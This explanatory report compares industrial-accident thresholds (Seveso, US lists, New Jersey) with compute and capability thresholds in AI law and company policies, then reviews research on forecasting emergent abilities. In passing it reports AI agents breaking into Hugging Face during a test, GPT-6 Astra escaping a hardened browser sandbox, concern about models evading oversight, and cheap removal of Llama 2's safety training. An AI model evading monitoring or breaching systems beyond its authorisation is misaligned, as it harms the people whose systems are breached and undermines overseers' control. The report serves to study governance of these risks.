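The rest of the reactor's contents would hardly have counted. Tetrachlorobenzene and trichlorophenol are very toxic to aquatic life, with a lower-tier threshold of 100 tonnes, so a two-tonne charge adds 0.02 to the environmental sum. The xylene was above its boiling point, where the threshold is 10 tonnes, and adds 0.06 to the physical sum. Caustic soda and glycol add nothing. Without the clause, the plant could have come under today's Directive only if the site held stocks elsewhere of roughly fifty times what was in the reactor. Such stocks are possible, since accounts of the accident list the reactor's charge but not the contents of the storerooms, but nothing suggests that the plant's inventory would have shown the danger.

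If the directive had covered the plant, it would have addressed some of what went wrong. A safety report must review past accidents with the same substances and processes, and Sambeth found that this literature search was missing. For the external emergency plan, the company would have had to tell the authorities beforehand what the reactor could release. In 1976 the company could not supply this information even after the accident, and evacuation did not begin for more than two weeks.

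### Two accidents at Rouen

Lubrizol's lubricant additive plant in Rouen was already upper tier because of its stock. On 21 January 2013, a tank with about 36 tonnes of a zinc dithiophosphate, a sulphur-rich additive that protects engines from wear, overheated and began to decompose. It gave off mercaptans, which gas companies add to natural gas because people can smell them at a few parts per billion. The smell reached Paris and the south of England.

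Chemists knew that these additives release hydrogen sulphide and mercaptans when they get too hot, and safety data sheets warn of it, so the type of product was foreseeable. If the additive was about 15% sulphur and all the sulphur had turned into hydrogen sulphide, the tank would have produced 5.7 tonnes of the gas, just over the lower-tier threshold of 5 tonnes. The clause could therefore have mattered at a smaller plant with the same tank. Here it added nothing to the site's duties, and the quantity of gas that caused the alarm was far too small to count towards any threshold. A French court fined the company €4,000 for negligence in 2014. In August of that year the government told its services how to arrange rapid air sampling after industrial accidents, since the authorities had been slow to measure the gas, but the thresholds did not change.

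The fire of 26 September 2019 was much larger. It burned about 9,500 tonnes of goods, 5,253 on Lubrizol's site and 4,252 in the neighbouring warehouses of a haulage firm, Normandie Logistique. Soot fell along a plume more than 20 kilometres long, and the authorities restricted the sale of milk and crops from over a hundred municipalities. Residents wanted to know what they had breathed in, but the prefecture (the state's local administration) took five days to publish Lubrizol's list of what had burned, and the list did not show which substances the fire had produced.

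Lubrizol was in the upper tier in any case, and a fire in a storage building is a standard scenario for such a site. French rules at the time did not require the safety report to specify what the smoke would contain. Under an order of 24 September 2020, operators of Seveso sites must now list the types of decomposition product that a major fire could emit, including those from packaging and buildings, and rank them by likely quantity and toxicity. They must also keep an up-to-date inventory of stored materials that they can hand over during an emergency. The listing duty has no tonnage threshold, so it also covers products like the mercaptans of 2013, which do harm in small amounts.

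This reform changes what an operator must write once its site is covered, not which sites are covered. Normandie Logistique is a more revealing case for the clause, because its goods made up 45% of the tonnage that burned and it was not a Seveso site. Under KAS-43's rates, a fire that consumes 214 tonnes of carbon, equal to 5% of the weight of the goods the firm lost, produces enough carbon monoxide to reach the upper-tier threshold. A warehouse full of oils, packaging and other organic goods would easily contain more carbon than that.

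On a literal reading of Article 3(12), with the German method of calculation, the warehouse was an upper-tier site the day before the fire, though nobody in France had treated it as one. After the fire, the government instead tightened its ordinary permit rules for warehouses, which apply without any calculation of smoke. This was probably the better remedy, because a literal reading of the clause would also cover the many ordinary warehouses that the LAI's precondition is meant to exclude. But the words "including storage activities" did little in practice for the kind of storage that turned out to be dangerous.

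### Acid and bleach at Atchison

Both the German and the British guidance use accidental mixing as their example. In one of the best-documented cases, on 21 October 2016, a driver delivering sulphuric acid to the MGPI Processing plant in Atchison, Kansas, connected his hose to the filling line of a bleach tank. The acid and bleach lines stood close together and looked alike. About 4,000 gallons of acid ran into 5,850 gallons of sodium hypochlorite solution, and a cloud containing chlorine drifted over the town. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in 2018 that more than 140 people sought medical attention and some 11,000 had to leave or stay indoors.

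The clause would probably not have covered the same accident in Europe. That much bleach weighs about 26 tonnes. At the 12.5% strength used in the earlier bleach example, it could release slightly more than 3 tonnes of chlorine, and the lower-tier threshold is 10 tonnes. The bleach would add 0.26 to the environmental sum. Without other dangerous substances, the site would have stayed outside the Directive, whatever couplings it used.

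Nobody at Atchison died, and the Directive is meant for major accidents, so a threshold that excludes the site is not obviously wrong. But a release that sends 140 people to seek treatment is close to or above the level of harm that makes an accident reportable at a covered site. The chlorine threshold suits stored cylinders, which operators can surround with detectors and keep away from houses, better than it suits gas that forms without warning at a filling point. The CSB recommended better hose connections and closer cooperation between delivery firms and the plants they supply. Neither sulphuric acid nor bleach is on the federal lists used to decide which plants need a process-safety programme.

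### What happens where the law uses lists

Those lists belong to two sets of rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers through its Process Safety Management standard of 1992, which covers about 137 listed toxic and reactive chemicals, and flammable substances above 10,000 pounds. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the public through its Risk Management Program, which lists 140 toxic and flammable substances. Neither has a provision like the generated-substances clause. Coverage depends on whether a plant holds a listed chemical, so a reaction between two unlisted ones does not bring the plant within the rules, however violent it is.

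The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) began the study published as *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) after an explosion at the Morton International dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, injured nine people in 1998. Its staff searched accident databases and other records for serious incidents at fixed sites between January 1980 and June 2001 in which an uncontrolled chemical reaction caused harm. They also surveyed companies, visited plants and held a public hearing.

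Of the 167 incidents found, 48 killed a total of 108 people, an average of five deaths a year. Runaway reactions accounted for about 35% of the incidents, and 37% released toxic gas. Only about a quarter took place in chemical reactors, and the others involved storage tanks, drums, pipework and similar equipment. That supports the 2012 decision to extend the European clause to storage.

More than half of the incidents involved chemicals that neither OSHA nor the EPA covered. OSHA had chosen its reactive chemicals mainly by a fire-protection rating of how unstable each one is by itself. According to the CSB, about 60% of the incidents involved chemicals that had no such rating or a rating of zero, meaning no special hazard. Rating chemicals individually cannot predict much about accidents that depend on two of them coming into contact.

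The CSB also found that more than 90% of the incidents involved hazards already described in publicly available literature. This is the best evidence that a standard of reasonable foresight can work, because a competent operator could have looked up the reaction in those cases. It also fits ICMESA, where the relevant paper came out five years before the accident. The figure is probably somewhat high, because investigators can more easily classify an accident as reactive when it has a familiar explanation. Older records were often incomplete, and the CSB cautioned against reading trends into them. Only about 20% of the cases had a record of both the causes and the lessons.

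The share that fell outside the lists cannot be applied directly to Europe, because Seveso's hazard categories would cover some of the unlisted American chemicals. The CSB's figure shows how much a pure list can miss, but the study did not address how much of that the categories already cover and how much remains for the clause.

### New Jersey's thresholds

New Jersey had its own reason to act. In April 1995 an explosion at Napp Technologies in Lodi killed five workers while they were blending a powder that reacts with water. In 2003 the state extended its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act rules to reactive mixtures. The rules now name some reactive substances individually and also cover any mixture that contains one of about forty chemical groups known to react strongly. For these mixtures, the threshold depends on the heat of reaction, in other words the energy that each gram can release:

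| Heat of reaction (calories per gram) | Threshold (pounds) | Threshold (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 13,100 | 5.9 |
| 200 to 300 | 8,700 | 3.9 |
| 300 to 400 | 6,500 | 2.9 |
| 500 to 600 | 4,400 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 or more | 2,400 | 1.1 |

The thresholds are based on a constant amount of energy. Multiplying the upper end of each band by its threshold always gives about 2.6 million, which converts to about 5 gigajoules, the energy of about 1.2 tonnes of TNT. Every covered vessel therefore has at least roughly this potential for damage. The Seveso thresholds have no such common basis.

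A laboratory can measure the heat of reaction before anything goes wrong, so the operator does not have to predict which valve will fail. This removes most of the disagreement about foreseeability, but a test based on heat of reaction also misses some hazards. The mixture in the earlier calorimeter example released only 72 calories per gram, so in New Jersey it would not count at any quantity, although it could overheat by 150 °C.

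The bigger gap is that New Jersey's threshold does not take account of poisons a reaction could create. ICMESA's charge weighed about 15,300 pounds, so it would have been over the threshold if the mixture could release at least 100 calories per gram, and outside the rules if it could release only 90. The kilogram of dioxin would have made no difference in either case. The rules also apply only to substances that a company mixes on purpose in a process vessel, so a driver's mistake like the one at Atchison would not count. New Jersey's test is easy to apply to explosions. The European clause is broader because it is meant to cover toxic products as well, but it leaves much more room for argument.

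The CSB recommended that OSHA and the EPA extend their rules to reactive hazards. It suggested objective criteria to OSHA, such as the heat of reaction or the amount of toxic gas released, which together would have covered both kinds of danger. OSHA did not adopt them, and the CSB rated its response unacceptable. OSHA raised the subject again after the fertiliser explosion at West, Texas, in 2013, when it asked for public comments on a broader revision of its standard. Reactive hazards were still on a list of possible changes at a stakeholder meeting in October 2022. The EPA revised its own programme in 2024 without adding a test for reactivity, so more than twenty years after the study the federal rules still relied mainly on lists of substances.

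### Sites covered only because of the clause

No published figure shows how many European establishments are in a tier only because of what an accident could generate. The European Commission breaks the sites down by country, tier and type of activity, but not by the substance or rule that brought them in. The number can't be inferred from the slow rise in total sites until 2018 either, because the Commission links that rise to both the enlargement of the EU and the wider scope of the 2012 Directive, without separating their effects.

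Accident records cannot fill the gap. The Directive defines a major accident as one at an establishment it covers, so if an operator or authority wrongly leaves a site out, a disaster there does not have to appear in the EU database. The database can show accidents at covered sites, but it is almost no help in finding the failure that matters most for the clause, a dangerous site that nobody counted. Normandie Logistique is known mainly because its goods burned along with those of an upper-tier neighbour.

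National authorities could roughly count the sites the clause covers. Every covered operator must notify them of its dangerous substances, so a site that lists chlorine or hydrogen fluoride but never stores it would stand out. The next national reports, covering 2023 to 2026, are due in 2027 and use a shorter format that focuses on standardised numbers. One extra field for the reason a site is covered would be enough to collect the count.

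## What do AI rules count, and at what moment?

AI laws mostly sort developers by training compute, while the largest AI companies' own safety policies attach duties to capabilities.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommended using both compute and capability. Compute would be a first filter to pick out the models worth examining, and capability would be the main trigger for safety measures. In principle they would have preferred a limit on risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules set such a limit by requiring that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For AI, they considered risk estimates still too unreliable to base decisions on.

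### The EU's 10^25 presumption

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There is no standard test for this, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

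A developer can work out the compute from its plans, either from the hardware or from the design of the model:

compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

If a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and expects them to run at 40% of that speed, the chips will together perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 operations after about 29 days. For the usual kind of language model, the developer can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by roughly six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

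Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. In the hardware example, the model crosses the threshold on day 29, but the developer knew from the plan that this would happen. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore expect providers to estimate the total before they start the main training run. A notification can reach the Commission before the model exists, much as a permit for 12 tonnes of chlorine puts a site in the lower tier before any chlorine arrives.

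The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with more than that normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video, and its provider then has documentation and copyright duties. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 10^25.

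The 10^25 threshold creates a presumption, which a provider can try to rebut by showing that its model has unusual characteristics and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, how autonomously the model can act, and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Nobody can count users until release, so this route can bring a model into the class long after training ended.

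### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can show they comply with these duties by following the Code of Practice that independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, brings capability into the EU system by requiring companies that sign it to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one that none of their models has reached. They must also estimate when they reasonably foresee building a model that goes beyond the highest tier they have reached.

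The chapter calls for lighter tests at set points during development, for example after a certain amount of training compute, and for fuller evaluations before release. Some testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators look for unexpected behaviour and abilities as well as the dangers already listed. Compute determines whether the provider is in the class, and the provider's own forecasts and tests then help determine how much protection the model needs.

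### California and New York

A 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the federal government before developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the main US compute thresholds are now in state laws.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26 operations and includes compute used for later fine-tuning. It covers anyone who has started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute. The heavier duties fall on developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that sets out the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Each developer writes its own thresholds, but the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable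 and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Other duties come later. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model and normally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

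OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European requirements. It covers released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses internally, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

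### Capability thresholds in company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It describes a High and a Critical threshold for each area in words. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process itself when connected to the right equipment.

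A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

High models need security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. Critical models need safeguards during development even if OpenAI never intends to release them. The Framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. This requirement applies earlier than the rules for High models, but it still depends on someone noticing that a model is, or soon will be, Critical.

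For self-improvement, that can be very late. One sign of the Critical level is that a model has helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and has kept up that pace for several months. The Framework calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent.

OpenAI's own staff do most of the measuring. They run automated tests with "indicative thresholds" that they set in advance, and can add expert assessments or outside evaluations. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Test scores alone do not settle the classification, because the Framework also relies on "holistic judgment". If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own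 requirements, but it must announce this, stay more protective than the competitor and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind also use capability thresholds. Early versions of their policies scheduled tests by compute. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test again whenever effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that testers get a warning before a model needs the full safeguards. The right size for this margin depends on how far the next model will advance, which is hard to predict.

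### Classifying a model nobody is sure about

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that uses a computer to carry out tasks, as High in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that it met the definition. By December OpenAI was planning as though any new model could pose a High risk, according to the Bloomberg news item *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025).

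Precaution takes relatively little extra work at the High level, since a company can reuse most safeguards from one release to the next. But it makes the label less informative, because "High" can now mean either that a model has the capability or that nobody has ruled it out.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much interpretation goes into the label. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives results for four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The threshold is the 80th-percentile expert score in three of them and the experts' consensus score in the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge.

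| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions, and the threshold is 48 correct answers. Astra got 38 right. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a refusal does not show that the model lacks the answer. Counting Astra's 16 refusals and evasive answers as correct brings the total to 54, so whether it reaches the threshold depends on how those answers are counted. OpenAI also thought that two of the four tests might have become too easy to be useful. It concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High.

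For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI instead relied on the four tests it now uses, and Astra passed none of them. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will assemble around their contents, and Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set the thresholds for the other three with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that choosing them was difficult. It took these results as enough to conclude that Astra did not need Critical safeguards in biology, even though the same document describes test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

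### How Astra became Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI applied a more cautious standard to Astra's cyber capabilities. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before from expert assessments and a few days of test results. Without waiting for a firmer finding, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

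OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

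It is hard to tell how much of this the capability finding would have caused on its own. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but the incident prompted much of the new security work, including the two-week pause.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, based on several kinds of test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. But the result was suspect because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 more recently published flaws, and Astra found and used two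 previously unknown flaws while working on them. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

These results are strong evidence for the first condition but do not settle it, because the definition requires attacks on "many" critical systems, and how many browsers and operating systems count as "many" is a matter of judgement. Later evidence suggests that the judgement was sound, at least for this family of models. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

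It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework. In April 2025 it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision. The framework called for a halt until the company had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI paused some work, continued smaller runs under stricter controls, and restarted its largest run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. This may be a reasonable way to carry out the rule, but OpenAI both wrote the standard and decided when it had met it, so outsiders have little basis for disagreeing.

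The dates also show how late a capability finding can come. OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's tool use only on 7 August. For some time before that, it ran the model with less oversight, even though the model may already have been Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes earlier checks. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI also cuts the systems that train its most advanced models off from the live internet. These measures protect against capabilities that nobody has measured yet, without anyone having to predict which ones will appear.

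### Objections to counting compute

Compute is an imperfect guide to capability, and capability is an imperfect guide to risk, which also depends on who can use a model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and argue that compute should never decide by itself whether a company may release a model. Compute can still serve as a filter, which only has to find the models that deserve a closer look. The EU's rules for rebuttal and designation also allow for errors in both directions, although a small model has to come to the Commission's attention before it can be designated.

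A second problem is that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the link between compute and capability changes as algorithms improve. If developers needed half as much compute each year for the same result, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take only 1.25 × 10^24 in 2027, well below the EU threshold. As budgets grow, models that are no longer near the frontier also cross the threshold, so there are reasons both to lower it and to raise it. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and California's technology department has to review the state's definitions every year. Toh and Jain suggest that compute should set only a model's minimum class. Test results or a high degree of autonomy could move the model into a stricter class, but low compute could not move it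 out of one.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training. OpenAI's 2025 framework acknowledged that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before. To account for later improvements, the EU and California count the compute used in later training. Neither counts the compute a model uses to answer a question, although the same model often performs better when it has more time to work on a problem.

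Compute thresholds are weakest against people who alter a published model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model that anyone could download. The change used far less compute than the EU's one-third rule covers, and no sensible compute threshold would catch it. It makes available dangerous abilities that the developer had tried to block, though it gives the model no new knowledge. Toh and Jain propose testing whether a model's safeguards survive such changes before anyone publishes it.

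A developer could also stop just short of the threshold or understate its total. This objection is weaker, because a large training run leaves chip logs, cloud bills and electricity records. A regulator would find it much harder to show that a company had chosen easy tests or had not tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities.

### A measure between the two

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity as the main basis for shared capability thresholds, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

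perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers can calculate it at any point during training, long before they could run a full set of expert assessments. Unlike compute, which measures only the effort that went into training, perplexity measures what the model has learned.

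However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The figures OpenAI published came from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. Perplexity also gives little information about control. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that, for this reason, OpenAI wants developers to show that they can monitor a model's behaviour well enough before it crosses the first threshold. Astra would have been a difficult case, since its system card reports that it is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

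Compute and capability tests answer different questions, and a developer gets the answers at different times:

| | Training compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer measures | Arithmetic operations used in training | What the model can do in tests and expert trials |
| Example of a threshold | 10^25 FLOP (EU), 10^26 operations (California) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help |
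| When a figure is available | Before the run, from the plan | Once there is a trained model, or a partly trained version, to test |
| Who decides the result | The developer calculates it, and a regulator can check the records | The developer's leadership, after internal review and sometimes outside tests |
| What follows | Notification, evaluation and incident reporting | Safeguards before release, or during development at OpenAI's Critical level |
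| Closeness to the danger | Distant, and weaker as algorithms improve | Closer, though harm also depends on users and defences |
| Typical errors | Misses efficient or altered models and includes harmless large ones | Misses abilities the tests fail to bring out, and relies on tests that models outgrow or have already seen |

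## Can developers foresee the capabilities that training will produce?

Developers can forecast a model's overall performance fairly well before they train it, but it is much harder to forecast a particular ability, such as exploiting a flaw in a browser. Even after training, tests can miss an ability the model has. These limits make it harder to assign models to tiers, because company thresholds describe particular dangerous abilities rather than overall performance.

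### Predictable loss, surprising skills

A language model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity, so lower is better. It falls along a smooth curve as developers increase compute, data and model size together. Developers can use this relationship, called a scaling law, to estimate the loss of a large training run from a series of small ones.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) points out that performance on individual tasks does not follow such smooth curves. Models in the GPT-3 family with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. A model with 13 billion parameters got it right 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of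 what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance across tasks changes slowly.

They also described how testing may miss an ability, because a language model accepts any input and nobody may learn of the ability until somebody types something that calls on it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, had adapted GPT-3 for storytelling, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic.

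Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Their survey lists about twenty, with the training compute at which each first appeared. Three-digit addition appeared at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP in GPT-3. Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, needed about a hundred times more, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in Google's PaLM. GPT-3 had done no better than guessing on that test, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the reason. More scale turned out to be enough, since PaLM had no significant change of architecture.

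### When the scoring creates the jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has L steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

chance of full success = p^L

For a task with 30 steps, this gives:

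| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 30 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 21% |
| 0.98 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 74% |

A researcher with 100 test problems would probably see no successes when accuracy per step is 0.80, about four at 0.90 and about 55 at 0.98. The two increases in accuracy are similar in size, but the researcher would barely notice the first, while the second would look like a new ability.

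Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether apparent jumps in ability come from how ability is measured. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, instead of marking each one right or wrong, the improvement became smooth. When they generated more test problems, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

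Critics replied that some jumps remain when the scoring is gradual. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still found them on two standard benchmarks when they measured the probability of the correct answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to one of the gradual measures, the Brier score, because a model can improve on it without learning anything about which answer fits which question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that the jumps "evaporate". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures shift abruptly at the same point in the training of very small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings,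 probably reaches the fairest conclusion so far, that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

A jump that comes from the scoring can matter as much as any other to somebody deciding on safeguards. Full success is the right thing to measure, because an attack that fails at step 29 of 30 has still failed. The 2023 paper's practical lesson is to forecast accuracy per step, which changes smoothly, and then convert it into a success rate for the whole task. But the conversion magnifies errors, so a forecast of 95% per step, give or take 3 percentage points, becomes anything from 8% to 55% for a 30-step task.

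### Predicting a model from smaller ones

Even on tasks without a jump, benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the reason using multiple-choice tests of five model families. They correlated compute with the probability a model gave to the correct answer. On one science test, this correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer's probability only with those of the other options, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

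Suppose a smaller model gives the correct option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.30 and a wrong option 0.25, while a larger model gives them 0.35 and 0.40. The larger model assigns the correct answer a higher probability, but it chooses the wrong one. To forecast the score, a developer would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options too.

This difficulty is smaller for tasks in which the model writes out a solution. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi et al., 2025) predicts how often the Pythia model trained with the most compute would solve school maths problems, based on models in the same family trained with less. The forecasts were reliable only if at least one of those models had used about a hundredth or more of the target's compute. In those cases, the error was about 10% of the logarithm of the success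 rate. For a true rate of 5%, the forecast would fall between roughly 4% and 7%, which is good enough for most purposes. But the target model used 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 460 times less than the EU's threshold, and the forecasts covered only the first phase of training.

These forecasts need at least a few successes to extrapolate from, so an ability that no existing model shows is harder to predict. Snell and colleagues attempted this by fine-tuning small models on a task, meaning that they trained them further on worked examples. The ability then appeared at a lower level of general competence than it would have without fine-tuning, and the more examples they used, the lower that level was. By fitting a curve to this shift and extrapolating back to almost no examples, they could predict the level at which a model without fine-tuning would acquire the ability.

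They tried this on four benchmarks, using only models that still scored close to chance. Their predictions of the loss at which each ability would appear were within 0.1 of the correct value, and some used models trained with only a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. If the compute of large training runs doubles every nine months, by one common estimate, that is 18 months' notice. But early scaling-law measurements suggest that loss falls by only about 3% with each doubling of compute. An error of 0.1 on a loss near 2 therefore amounts to more than one doubling, which in the worst case could use up most of the notice.

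The method also needs a benchmark and a few hundred worked examples of the task. For a dangerous ability, the developer would have to compile instructions for doing harm and train small models on them. A well-secured laboratory could do that, but it would be creating a small model with the dangerous ability.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used public data on 38 models to compare six ways of predicting the best models' benchmark scores. It fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones. Some methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an intermediate measure of general ability, either an Elo rating (from a site where users choose between two models' answers) or a single factor that explains most of the variation across benchmarks. The table gives each method's typical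 error, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the general factor | 0.105 | 0.082 |

In both two-step methods, forecasts based on date were more accurate than forecasts based on compute, probably because date also reflects better algorithms. However, the differences rest on few data points and some test periods lasted only two months, so the table is weak evidence about forecasts made a year ahead.

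### Signals during a training run

A developer can also watch for early signs of an ability during training. Howe (2026) did this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous token, so Howe used that component as a warning sign.

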